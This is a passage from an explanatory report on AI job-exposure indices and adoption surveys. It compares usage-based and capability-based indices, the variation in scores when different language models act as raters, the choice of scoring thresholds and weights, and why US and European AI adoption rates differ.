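A newer group of indices uses records of what people do with chatbots. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, matches conversations and automated requests to O\*NET tasks. According to Mouchel and colleagues, a task scores zero unless the data include at least 100 observations of people using Claude for it at work and GPT-4 rated it above E0 in Eloundou and colleagues' study. Tasks that meet both conditions score between 0.5 and 1, scoring higher if users tend to hand the task over to Claude instead of working on it with Claude.

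Under the second condition, a task that GPT-4 rated E0 in 2023 scores zero however often people now use Claude for it. The Anthropic index therefore can't provide an independent check on the rubric. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match scored above zero on the index.

Microsoft's index matches conversations with its Copilot chatbot to broader work activities. It also accounts for how often the AI succeeded and whether it helped with at least a moderate part of the activity, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, a guide from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

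Usage scores combine exposure with adoption, so multiplying them by an adoption rate would count adoption twice. A low score is also hard to interpret. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) points out that in sectors where organisations are slow to adopt AI, observed use can severely understate what it can do.

Chatbot users are also not a cross-section of the workforce. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of US employment but 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of enterprise ones. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) tested how much this matters. They built ten versions of a score that multiplies the task rubric by each occupation's share of conversations. The versions differed only in the source of the conversations, which came from several releases of Claude consumer and enterprise data and from Copilot. They used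 each version to estimate how employment in exposed occupations had changed since 2022, with survey data covering 13.1 million person-years.

The estimates varied in size by a factor of 1.9, and the consumer and enterprise data from Claude gave opposite signs in every release that had both. One standard deviation more exposure was associated with a 0.12 percentage point fall in employment with the earliest consumer data and a 0.22 point fall with the latest.

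Yin and Ogut propose a correction:

corrected score = score ÷ (share of conversations ÷ share of employment)

For computer and mathematical occupations in the consumer data, this means dividing by about 9.4. The correction reduced the estimated effect on employment by 42% for Copilot and by 93% for Claude, which left the Claude estimate statistically indistinguishable from zero. The correction accounts only for differences in which occupations use the chatbot. Workers may also use it for an unrepresentative selection of their tasks, but Yin and Ogut could not correct for that because no representative survey records time spent on each O\*NET task.

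### The same occupation on different indices

Indices that use different methods can give the same job very different scores. The table includes two indices from 2026. Mouchel and colleagues had seven AI models read relevant news and research and then apply an updated version of the language-model rubric. They weighted the models' scores to fit Claude usage. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) scores exposure to AI agents that can carry out whole workflows.

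| Occupation | One index | Another index |
|---|---|---|
| Animal scientists | Beta, human raters: 78%, fifth highest | Suitability for machine learning: 3.09 out of 5, second lowest |
| Court reporters | Beta, GPT-4: 96%, third highest | Mouchel and colleagues: 21% |
| Paralegals | Beta, GPT-4: 53% | Mouchel and colleagues: 86% |
| Postal service clerks | AIOE: ranked 16th | Agentic AI: ranked 159th |

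Animal scientists probably score low on suitability for machine learning because research seldom provides the clear, repeated results that machine learning needs. Language models, however, can help with a scientist's reading, analysis and writing. Eloundou and colleagues' human raters also mostly scored general work activities without knowing which occupations they belonged to, so the 78% may partly reflect research in general.

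The gap for court reporters is harder to explain by a difference in purpose, because both scores are based on whether AI can halve the time a task takes. But Mouchel and colleagues told their models to split each task into steps and rate it by the step that takes up most of the time. For a court reporter, that may be the hearing itself, which AI can't shorten.

Postal clerks rank much lower on the agentic index because it gives lower scores to work that requires physical presence or dealing with people. Yet across the 193 matched occupations, the rank correlation between the agentic index and AIOE is 0.84. An employer or union looking up one occupation can reach opposite conclusions depending on the index, even when the indices agree closely overall.

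### How closely the indices agree

*Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) compares three indices across 773 occupations. AIOE correlates at 0.86 with the GPT-4 version of Eloundou and colleagues' score. Webb's patent index is almost uncorrelated with either (0.03 and −0.03).

Eloundou and colleagues found little relationship between their scores and an "AI Occupational Exposure Score", but this is compatible with the first of these results, the high correlation between AIOE and beta. They used a 2018 forerunner of AIOE and held several other indices constant, so their result shows that the older score adds little once the others are known.

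The indices also disagree about whether AI affects mainly low-paid or high-paid work. The ILO brief reports how each index correlates with wages, drawing on a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*. The comparison includes Frey and Osborne's 2017 index of automation risk, which predates language models.

| Index | Correlation with wages |
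|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | −0.56 |
| Suitability for machine learning | −0.07 |
| Webb (AI patents) | 0.27 |
| ILO, 2023 version | 0.28 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 0.42 |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | 0.54 |

Whether higher-paid or lower-paid workers are more exposed affects any chain that measures exposure as a share of pay. Suppose half of all workers earn $40,000 and the other half earn $80,000. If exposure is 40% in the lower-paid half and 20% in the higher-paid half, the average worker is 30% exposed, but the exposed share of pay is 27%. Swapping the two exposure rates leaves the average at 30% but raises the exposed share of pay to 33%.

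Correlations also don't measure the overall level of exposure, which chained estimates depend on. If one index scored every occupation half as high as another, their correlation would be 1, but the first would produce a chained estimate half as large. Mouchel and colleagues' index has a rank correlation of 0.92 with beta, but it puts 30.1 million workers in occupations that are more than 50% exposed, compared with 36.2 million for beta.

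### Exposure to AI or cognitive work?

Rai suggests that AIOE and the GPT-4 scores may agree closely because both largely measure how much a job depends on mental rather than physical abilities. Rai compared them with simple indices of cognitive and manual ability. AIOE correlates at 0.85 with the cognitive index and −0.91 with the manual one, while the GPT-4 scores correlate at 0.70 and −0.83. The AI applications within AIOE also add little to one another, since a single underlying factor accounts for about 88% of their variation.

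Sartor and colleagues found something similar when they tested their own robot index. They replaced their detailed ratings with a crude rule that scores each of the 19 physical abilities as one and every other ability as zero. The resulting ranking of occupations correlated at 0.93 with the original. Most of the ranking therefore came from O\*NET's description of the jobs, and relatively little from the ratings of what robots can do.

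These results don't show that the indices are wrong. Language models work with text, so an accurate index of exposure to them should give higher scores to cognitive work. But anything else that affects office jobs can then look like an effect of AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and that the change tracked interest rates.

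Webb's patent index correlates at only 0.13 with cognitive ability, so this problem hardly affects it. But that doesn't make it a better measure of AI exposure, and Rai notes that its validity is untested.

Swapping AIOE for beta in a chained estimate is therefore a weak test of the exposure link. As Yu points out, both use O\*NET data, so their agreement is not independent evidence. The same caution applies to *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), which correlates highly with Eloundou and colleagues' scores despite using completely different prompts. The paper treats this as validation of the method, but both indices rely on AI models as raters, and an error common to those models could also produce the correlation.

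A Princeton thesis, *Your Job at Risk?* (2026), used factor analysis to try to separate what eight indices have in common from their errors. In its simplest form, the method assumes that:

index score = (a constant × true exposure) + error

The model allows the constant to differ between indices but requires the errors to be independent. The eight indices didn't fit this model. The results suggested two underlying factors instead of one, and substantial correlation between the errors. Some indices had little or no correlation with any of the others.

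The thesis found that the GPT-4 version of beta was the most reliable index, in the sense that it follows the estimated common factor most closely. That makes it a reasonable default, but if most of the indices share an error, the common factor will include some of that error too.

### Where the differences come from

Some of the largest differences arise because the indices were designed with different technologies in mind. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) compares an index of exposure to generative AI with other measures. The index has a rank correlation of −0.58 with Frey and Osborne's automation risk, −0.47 with Webb's robot index, 0.21 with suitability for machine learning, and between 0.75 and 0.80 with other indices of generative AI. Telemarketers rank third from the bottom in Sartor and colleagues' robot index but first in a version of AIOE limited to language modelling.

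Even indices of the same technology can describe different years. The three capability-based indices that the BLS uses all assume AI no more advanced than was available in mid-2023. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best models now score about 26% higher than GPT-4 on an index of general capability. That figure can't be used to scale up exposure, because it doesn't show which additional tasks the newer models can do.

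Researchers also disagree about whether to count what AI could do or what people use it for. General paediatricians have a beta of 48%, which Mouchel and colleagues think may be too high. Usage-based indices may understate lawyers' exposure, since many lawyers use specialist legal software that doesn't appear in Claude's logs.

Some researchers treat exposure as a risk of automation, others as potential for assistance, and others simply as potential for change. The ILO brief warns that policymakers often use these meanings interchangeably. AIOE does not distinguish replacement from assistance, while Anthropic's index gives more weight to tasks that users hand over completely.

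Indices also differ in how much each task counts towards an occupation's score. Eloundou and colleagues give the tasks that O\*NET calls "core" twice the weight of "supplemental" ones. They acknowledge that ignoring how important each task is leads to odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers. Suppose a barber has four tasks, and the two exposed ones, booking appointments and ordering supplies, take up 5% of the working day. The barber would be 50% exposed if tasks were weighted equally, but 5% exposed if they were weighted by time. Mouchel and colleagues weight tasks by estimated time, which suits a chained estimate better because Hulten's theorem requires cost shares.

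The last step is to combine the occupations into a national figure. Many reports count the workers whose occupations are more than 50% exposed, but that number does not measure the share of work that is exposed. If every occupation were 45% exposed, 45% of all work would be exposed, yet no worker would be counted. Changes in official occupation codes cause further mismatches. Sartor and colleagues' index and AIOE each cover 774 occupations, but only 682 codes match exactly.

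### When to combine indices

Indices built to answer different questions should differ, so a negative correlation between an index of exposure to robots and an index of exposure to language models is no reason to distrust either. But different questions can't explain cases like the court reporters, where two indices apply the same test to the same occupation and get 96% and 21%.

Averaging makes sense when several indices measure the same quantity on the same scale and their errors are at least partly independent. The ILO brief averages indices that don't meet these conditions. It rescales each one from 0 to 1 and takes the mean, although it notes that this doesn't make the indices interchangeable. The resulting measure gives high scores to both cognitively demanding and lower-skilled occupations, because the indices rank the two groups' exposure differently. Rescaling also gives some indices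 more influence than others. If the lowest suitability score (2.78) becomes 0 and the highest (3.90) becomes 1, half of all occupations fall between 0.55 and 0.64, so the suitability index does little to separate most occupations in the average.

The BLS treats AI capability and AI use separately. It converts each of five indices to percentile ranks, takes the median of the three that measure capability and the median of the two that measure use, and sorts occupations into four categories from "low" to "very high". This works well for career guidance, its intended purpose. But percentile ranks discard the level of exposure. If AI doubled the share of exposed tasks in every occupation, the ranks would stay the same.

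A combination of indices can also be useful for prediction, even without a clear definition of what it measures. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2023) used US unemployment records from 2010 to 2020 and found that individual indices did not predict unemployment risk, but a combination of them did. Lund and colleagues report that a weighted combination in a 2025 paper by Frank and others explained 29.8% of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations. Because its weights are chosen to predict unemployment, the combined score doesn't estimate how much work AI could affect, so it can't be used as the first estimate in a chain.

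All the indices start from lists of existing tasks, and averaging them cannot remove the limitation this creates. The ILO brief illustrates it with typewriter repair. Nobody built a machine to repair typewriters, so an automation index would have scored the job low, but computers eliminated the work by replacing typewriters.

The choice of index matters more for some uses than for others. Eckhardt and Goldschlag compared trends in US unemployment, retirement and job changes using five measures of exposure, and the results were broadly similar. The Princeton thesis repeated three statistical analyses with different indices, and the size or significance of the results changed noticeably in two of them.

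A chained estimate is even more sensitive to the choice of exposure figure. If Acemoglu's chain used the 15% of tasks that Eloundou and colleagues count as exposed to a language model alone, instead of 20%, the TFP gain would be 0.5%. With their 47% to 56% for language models plus additional software, the gain would be 1.6% to 1.8%. The comparison is rough because it replaces a share of pay with a share of tasks, but all the exposure figures come from the same study of the same technology.

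## How exposure scores change with the rater and the scoring rule

Published exposure indices differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much each difference matters. Several studies from 2026 isolate two of these differences by keeping the tasks fixed and changing only the rater, usually an AI model, or the scoring rule. Either change can alter the exposed share of work severalfold.

### One rubric, four models

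According to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, most headline-making studies of AI and jobs rely on a single set of scores, which GPT-4 produced for Eloundou and colleagues in 2023. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave the same rubric and O\*NET tasks to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, and found a 3.6-fold spread in mean exposure.

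*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) reports that the models gave matching labels to only 57% to 73% of tasks. Part of that agreement is due to chance. GPT-4 put about 45% of tasks at E0 (not exposed), 14% at E1 (exposed to a language model alone) and 41% at E2 (exposed only with additional software or image capabilities). Two raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 39% of tasks.

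Public summaries of the study differ on what its range of 14% to 51% measures. *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an article from Yin's university, Northwestern, gives it as the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect, and gives 3% to 51% as the share of occupations at high risk. But in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin describes 14% to 51% as the share of occupations with "high direct exposure". Northwestern's version fits the paper's abstract, which reports a 3.6-fold difference in mean exposure, because 51 is about 3.6 times 14. In Northwestern's figures, the share of high-risk occupations varies much more, by a factor of about 17.

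The 14% to 51% range probably covers only E1 tasks. GPT-5's scores were roughly twice GPT-4's on average, according to the Financial Times. Doubling GPT-4's 14% for E1 alone gives 28%, which is within the range. GPT-4's mean beta score, which gives E2 tasks half weight, is about 35%. Doubling that gives about 70%, well above the range.

In Acemoglu's chain, this exposure range would give a TFP gain of 0.46% to 1.7%. That spread is about the same as the one between Eloundou and colleagues' figures for language models alone and with additional software. The geometric mean of the exposure range's two ends is 27%, and each end is within a factor of 1.9 of it. The made-up chain in the section on combining errors used a factor of 2 for each link, and the choice of rater alone can account for nearly that much.

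The differences are even larger for some occupations. GPT-4 rated economists 10% exposed, GPT-5 just over 50%, and Claude 80%. Claude also gave high scores to managers, from chief executives to factory supervisors, because it rated AI as capable of supervising people. Gemini gave the same jobs very low scores. The models seem to interpret the question differently, so the gap is more than random error.

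The choice of rater also affects research that uses the scores. Yin and colleagues used different raters' scores to estimate how employment changed in more exposed work relative to less exposed work. For individual workers, the largest estimate was 2.4 times the smallest. For counties, the estimates ranged from a statistically significant fall in employment to an insignificant rise. The Financial Times reports that GPT-4's scores produced the fall and Gemini's the rise. Yin's opinion piece describes this as one model predicting job losses and another predicting gains, but an insignificant rise is also compatible with no effect.

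### Nine models and British jobs

*Nine Raters, One Index*, by Golo Henseke and colleagues, is a larger test using British jobs. It combines 44 general work activities, such as writing long documents, with 25 occupation groups, which gives 1,100 pairs to rate. The raters were three versions of Google's Gemini, five of OpenAI's GPT, and GLM 5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

For each cell, the models estimated the probability of each exposure level, counting an activity as exposed if AI would cut the time it takes by at least 25%. Henseke and colleagues gave half weight to latent exposure, which depends on extra software or image capabilities. They then weighted the activities by how important 5,784 British workers said each was in their own jobs.

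The models' rankings of jobs by exposure were largely similar, with a rank correlation between 0.74 and 0.92 for any two models. The exposure scores themselves differed far more. Mean exposure ranged from 29% to 46% across models, and the share of jobs scoring above 50% ranged from under 0.1% to 38%.

The share above 50% varies so much because many jobs score close to the cut-off. If scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, about 2% of jobs score above 50%. If the mean is 45% instead, about 31% do. The mean rises by half, but the number of "highly exposed" jobs increases more than thirteenfold. A chain that uses the mean is therefore much less sensitive to the choice of rater than a headline count of exposed jobs.

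Henseke and colleagues also tested which changes to the rating process affect the ranking most. A value of 1 in the table means that repeated ratings put the 1,100 cells in the same order.

| What changes between ratings | Reliability of a single rating |
|---|---|
| Random seed only, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.962 |
| Random seed only, GPT-4o | 0.891 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.845 |
| Model version, OpenAI | 0.841 |
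| Company | 0.756 |
| Model version, Google | 0.745 |

Running the same model again is a weak test of its scores. Switching to another version of Gemini changed the ranking about as much as switching to another company's model. Even a different prompt can affect a study's conclusions. In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues found a statistically significant association between GPT-4's scores and Webb's patent index, but it was not significant with a second prompt.

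Newer models don't consistently give higher scores. Mean exposure fell from 40% to 38% and then 29% across the three Gemini versions, while across OpenAI's models it rose from 35% to 46% and then returned to 35%. The differences therefore can't all reflect progress in AI between model releases.

Averaging several raters makes the result more stable. If k raters are equally reliable and each has reliability ρ, the reliability of their average is:

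k × ρ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

One rater in this study has a reliability of 0.75, so three together reach 0.90 and nine reach 0.96. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) found a similar pattern when it used fourteen models to score Chinese job adverts. A single model's reliability was 0.81 for exposure to language models but 0.57 for human complementarity, while the average of all fourteen reached at least 0.95 on every score.

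### Why some studies find that even the rankings disagree

Northwestern University reports that the rankings from Yin and colleagues' models "barely correlate with each other", which seems to contradict the British results. The form of the answers may partly explain the difference. Eloundou and colleagues' rubric gives each task a single label, scored 0, 0.5 or 1, so thousands of tasks tie. The British study collected probabilities, which can separate tasks that would otherwise get the same label.

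Henseke and colleagues ran both rubrics with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two rankings correlated at only 0.57, lower than for any two of the nine models under the probability rubric. Switching the rubric therefore changed the ranking more than switching the model did. The original rubric also gave a mean exposure of 54%, higher than any of the nine models gave under the probability rubric.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* found much closer agreement between models using a different rubric, which scores how feasible it is to train AI to do a task through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The main model's occupation scores correlated at 0.971 and 0.965 with those of two other models. The paper concludes that its index is highly robust to the choice of model. That holds for comparing occupations, but one model's mean score was 33.1, compared with 29.0 for the main model. In a chain that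 multiplies by the mean score, using the higher one would make the final estimate 14% larger.

### Thresholds, weights and cut-offs

Even with one perfectly consistent rater, the headline figure depends on three choices: how much time AI must save, how much weight to give tasks that need extra software, and how high an occupation must score to count as "highly exposed".

This example uses made-up numbers for four occupations with equal employment and pay. Each occupation has ten tasks that take equal time. The table shows how many tasks a language model alone could speed up (E1) and how many it could speed up only with extra software (E2).

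| Occupation | 25% time saving | 50% time saving |
|---|---|---|
| Copywriters | 6 E1, 3 E2 | 4 E1, 3 E2 |
| Accountants | 4 E1, 3 E2 | 2 E1, 4 E2 |
| Nurses | 1 E1, 5 E2 | 0 E1, 3 E2 |
| Roofers | 0 E1, 1 E2 | 0 E1, 0 E2 |

With the 25% threshold and a weight of 0.5, copywriters score (6 + 0.5 × 3) ÷ 10 = 75%. Accountants score 55%, nurses 35% and roofers 5%, for a mean of 42.5%. Two of the four occupations score above 50%, so a report could say that half of all workers are highly exposed. The other combinations give quite different answers:

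| Time saving required | Weight on E2 | Mean exposure | Workers in occupations above 50% | Workers in occupations above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 27.5% | 25% | 50% |
| 25% | 0.5 | 42.5% | 50% | 75% |
| 25% | 1 | 57.5% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 0 | 15% | 0% | 25% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 27.5% | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 1 | 40% | 50% | 75% |

The headline share ranges from 0% to 75% and the mean from 15% to 57.5%, depending on the rater and the scoring rule, even though the work and the technology are the same. No combination of rater and rule reverses the order of any two occupations.

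The threshold and the weight both affect the exposure figure in a chained estimate, so both have to match the later steps in the chain. The cut-off for "highly exposed" should not affect the chain, because it changes only how many workers are counted as highly exposed, not the share of work that is exposed.

Real data show similar effects. When Henseke and colleagues raised the threshold from 25% to 50%, the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, though the rankings of workers under the two thresholds correlated at 0.91. However, their appendix reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's mean exposure rose slightly under the stricter threshold, from 38% to 39%. This could not happen if a rater applied the rules consistently, because any task that meets the 50% threshold also meets the 25% one. Models may therefore not apply the stated percentage literally, so it is risky to treat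 the threshold as a measured minimum saving.

Mouchel and colleagues built an index that can be re-estimated as AI improves, and they varied the weight on E2 tasks. The table shows how many US workers, in millions, are in occupations that score above 50% under GPT-4's 2023 scores and under two versions of the new index, one of which is fitted to records of Claude use.

| Weight on E2 | GPT-4, 2023 | New index, not fitted to usage | New index, fitted to usage |
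|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The new index can show more or fewer exposed workers than GPT-4's ratings did, depending on the weight given to tasks that need extra software or image capabilities. Six of its seven models rated more tasks as E1 than GPT-4 did (13.5%), but they put 12% to 24% of tasks in the class that needs those extra capabilities, compared with GPT-4's 41%. The new rubric also assumes a more capable AI system, one that can browse the web and use office software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the rater.

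The weight can also affect the ranking, although rankings are stable under some changes to the scoring rule. The fitted index has a rank correlation with GPT-4's scores of 0.92 at a weight of 0.5, but 0.54 at a weight of 0.

Henseke and colleagues estimated the weight that best fit workers' own reports of using AI. The estimated weight was below 0.5 for most of the nine models and about a third for their main one. But using each model's estimated weight instead of 0.5 barely changed how well the index predicted AI use, so data on use give little reason to prefer one weight over another.

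### Information given to the rater and work left off the list

Mouchel and colleagues also tested the effect of the background material they gave their seven models. They kept the rubric unchanged and added the news and research, the instructions to split tasks into steps, and a description of the occupation's working conditions. This cut the number of workers in occupations above 50% from 69.0 million to 39.0 million. Because they added everything together, the experiment can't show which part caused the fall.

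Fitting the index to Claude usage reduced the number again, to 30.1 million. About 92% of the tasks had a usage score of zero, so the fitting procedure favoured models that gave low scores. It put just over half the total weight on Qwen3, the lowest-scoring of the seven models. The fall therefore comes partly from how the procedure treats tasks for which Claude is rarely used, and AI may be able to do some of those tasks.

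Compared with GPT-4's scores, the fitted index also lowers exposure proportionally more for low-paid workers than for high-paid ones. Mean exposure falls from 17.7% to 8.6% for the lowest-paid fifth of workers and from 49.8% to 41.8% for the highest-paid fifth. An exposure figure weighted by pay would therefore fall proportionally less than one that counts every worker equally.

Work missing from the task list creates another uncertainty. The 44 activities in the British study account for only about a third of working hours, and the index assumes that the remaining time is just as exposed. With a mean score of 40%, overall exposure would be roughly 13% if none of the remaining time were exposed and 80% if all of it were. Both extremes are unlikely, and Henseke and colleagues found that either assumption made the index worse at predicting which workers use AI. Their test supports a mixture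 of exposed and unexposed work but doesn't show the proportions.

### Including disagreement between raters in the margin of error

A study that uses one model's scores reports only the sampling error, as if the scores themselves were certain. Henseke and colleagues instead ran each analysis nine times, once with each model's scores, and combined the results using a formula that the statistician Donald Rubin developed for missing data:

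total variance = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

W is the average sampling variance of the individual estimates, B is the variance between the raters' estimates, and m is the number of raters. When the raters' scores lead to similar results, B is small and the total variance is close to W. The margin of error widens as the results differ more.

They used this to measure how pay and new job adverts changed after 2022 in more exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. The estimates below are in log points, where −0.020 means a fall of about 2%. Each estimate compares occupations whose exposure differs by one interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

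| | Pay | New job adverts | New job adverts, allowing for remote work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | −0.020 | −0.147 | +0.094 |
| Range across raters | −0.023 to −0.018 | −0.185 to −0.117 | −0.015 to +0.167 |
| Typical sampling error with one rater | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Share of total variance due to raters | 5% | 92% | 98% |

For pay, the sampling error of 0.007 gives a sampling variance (W) of about 0.000049. The variance between the nine estimates is about 0.0000023, which the formula raises to 0.0000025. Differences between raters make up about 5% of the total variance, so using a different model as the rater would hardly change the result.

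In the last column, W is 0.000088 and B is 0.0042, or 0.0047 after the adjustment, so differences between raters account for 98% of the total variance. The combined standard error is 0.069, more than seven times what a study with one rater would report. Seven of the nine models gave a statistically significant positive result, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave results slightly below zero. The average is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

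The result for adverts is so sensitive because jobs exposed to AI also tend to be jobs that people can do from home (the correlation is 0.82). Holding remote work constant removes much of the variation in exposure that the models agree on, and what remains depends heavily on which model produced the scores. The sample also has more than a million observations, so sampling error is very small relative to the disagreement between models.

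Neither result shows an effect of AI, because both trends began before ChatGPT. The pay gap between more and less exposed occupations was already narrowing, and job adverts for exposed occupations were already falling relative to those for other occupations.

Rubin's formula also has limits when the raters are AI models. Henseke and colleagues chose the nine models to cover several companies and versions, so they are not a random sample of all possible raters. The combined margin of error describes disagreement among those nine, and a tenth model's result could fall well outside it. The researchers therefore report the full range alongside the pooled result.

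### Ranks, levels and shared errors

Henseke and colleagues separate a model's rating of a cell into four parts:

rating = true exposure + error shared by all raters + the rater's own tendency + noise

Ranks are more stable than levels because a rater who scores everything 10 percentage points too high still puts the cells in the right order. The paper therefore converts exposure to percentile ranks before comparing it with pay and job adverts. Ranks are enough for comparing occupations, but a chained estimate needs the share of work that is exposed. The nine models' means range from 29% to 46%, and switching from the lowest to the highest would change a chained estimate by a factor of 1.6.

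Averaging more raters reduces noise and, if the raters are varied enough, the effect of their individual biases, but it does not reduce an error they all share. Suppose true exposure is 20% and every model scores every task 10 points too high. The models' scores would match and the ranking would be correct, but the chained estimate would be 50% too high. A shared error like this is plausible because AI models are trained on much of the same text, including articles about which jobs AI will affect.

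The British index has nearly the same rank correlation with the human version of Eloundou and colleagues' scores (0.758) as with the GPT-4 version (0.753), which suggests that the models' rankings don't simply reflect a bias peculiar to AI raters. But human and AI raters could share a bias because both have read the same predictions about AI, and a rank correlation can't show whether the scores are too high or too low overall.

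Data on workers' behavior depend less on the raters. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, linked AI use to detailed occupations and tasks in a representative US survey and found that exposure scores explain some, but far from all, of the variation in use. But low use doesn't prove that a score is too high. To test the level of the scores directly, researchers could time workers on a representative sample of tasks, with and without AI, and compare the share of tasks that meets the threshold with the raters' figure.

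## Why adoption rates for the same period differ

The next input in a chained estimate, after exposure, is an adoption rate, and at least three US rates are available for late 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) in their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used AI. Replacing the 23% in Acemoglu's chain with these figures would give a TFP gain of 0.52%, 1.2% or 2.2%, respectively.

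Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, compares the surveys behind the three figures.

| Survey | Who answers | What the headline rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), run by the Census Bureau | About 20,000 businesses every two weeks | Firms that used AI in any business function in the last two weeks, with every firm counting equally | 18% |
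| Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), run by academic and Federal Reserve economists | About 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 each quarter, recruited online | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU), run by the Atlanta Fed | Senior executives | Firms that use AI, weighted by their number of employees | 78% |

The three rates would differ even if every survey were perfect. Suppose an economy has ten firms, nine with 10 employees each and one with 110. The large firm and one small firm use AI. The adoption rate is 20% if every firm counts equally, but 60% if firms are weighted by number of employees, because 120 of the 200 workers work for a firm that uses AI. If half of those 120 use AI themselves, 30% of all workers are users. If the users do a tenth of their work with AI, and all work is worth the same, 3% of the economy's work is done with AI.

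US employment is similarly concentrated in large firms. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but provide 56% of employment, and they are the most likely to use AI.

Allen thinks differences in samples and units probably explain most of the variation. However, later Census data suggest that weighting explains less than half of the gap between the two business surveys. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed extra questions about AI that about 117,000 businesses answered in the BTOS that winter. They found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. Weighting therefore raises the rate by a factor of 1.8, but the SBU's 78% is still 2.4 times as high as the weighted rate.

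Allen suggests some reasons for the rest. The Census Bureau originally worded the BTOS question narrowly, to capture only significant use of AI, and businesses may still read the current version that way. Executives, by contrast, may feel pressure to say that their firm uses AI. Only about 10% of businesses responded to the BTOS while it included the extra questions, so those that did may not be typical. Of the respondents, 10% to 11% answered that they didn't know, but leaving them out would only raise the 18% to about 20%. The SBU's 78% also covers all kinds of AI. Its figure for large language models alone is 54%, which is a fairer comparison with the RPS.

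### How a change of wording moved the US figure

Until autumn 2025, the BTOS asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". In November, the Census Bureau changed the wording to "in any of its business functions". According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), the measured rate rose from about 10% to 17%.

Very little of that rise can be real growth. Under the old question, the rate had been rising by only about 0.3 percentage points a month, and a government shutdown interrupted the survey for only about six weeks before the question changed. A new sample doesn't explain the rise either, because the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* dates the start of that year's sample to July.

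The new wording raised adoption rates by different amounts in different industries, so no single factor converts the old series to the new one. Allen reports increases of 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing. An analyst who scaled up every industry's old figure by the national average increase would get both of these rates wrong.

Question design can also reverse the ranking of the United States and Europe. In early 2025, about 7% of US firms used AI to produce goods or services, compared with an EU average of about 4%, and only Austria and Sweden had higher rates than the US. But the main European survey shows firms a list of eight AI technologies and asks whether they use any of them for any purpose. Its headline figure is roughly 20%, about five times the EU rate for producing goods or services, so comparing it with the US figure of 7% makes Europe look far ahead.

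The St. Louis Fed economists used the European ratio to predict that 34% of US firms used AI for some purpose. When the Census Bureau asked the broader question, the share was half that. The economists attribute much of the remaining gap to the list in the European survey, which may remind respondents of uses that a general question misses. That is plausible, but it also means nobody yet has comparable figures for the two economies. Surveys of workers do find higher use in the United States.

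The Census Bureau changed the question again in October 2026. To comply with an executive order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new version also gives different examples, including generative tools for marketing and coding. This time there was no obvious jump. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the Census figures by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows 24.6% of firms using AI in the last survey with the old wording, then 24.2% and 25.0%.

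### From firms to functions to tasks

The BTOS counts a firm as an adopter whether it uses AI only to draft advertisements or throughout the business. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of adopting firms used AI in three or fewer business functions. The most common were sales and marketing (52% of adopters), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), while production and distribution were among the least common.

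Workers used AI for work-related tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms reported using it in a business function. Some employees evidently use AI in firms that don't consider themselves adopters. Weighting by employment raises the 23% to 41%.

That 41% is hard to reconcile with the RPS, in which 41% of workers use generative AI. If firms where anyone uses AI for a task employ 41% of the workforce, everyone at those firms would have to use it for both figures to be right. The populations differ slightly, because the RPS includes self-employed people with no staff and the BTOS doesn't. A more likely explanation is that managers don't know about all their employees' AI use, that the RPS's online panel includes too many AI users, or both.

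Adoption rates also differ among surveys of workers, mostly because the surveys define a user differently. The table draws on the RPS, Gallup, Pew Research Center's *About 1 in 5 U.S. workers now use AI in their job*, the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), and *AI and Time at Work* by Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026).

| Survey | Date | Who counts as a user | Users | Daily users |
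|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | September 2025 | Does at least some work with AI | 21% | – |
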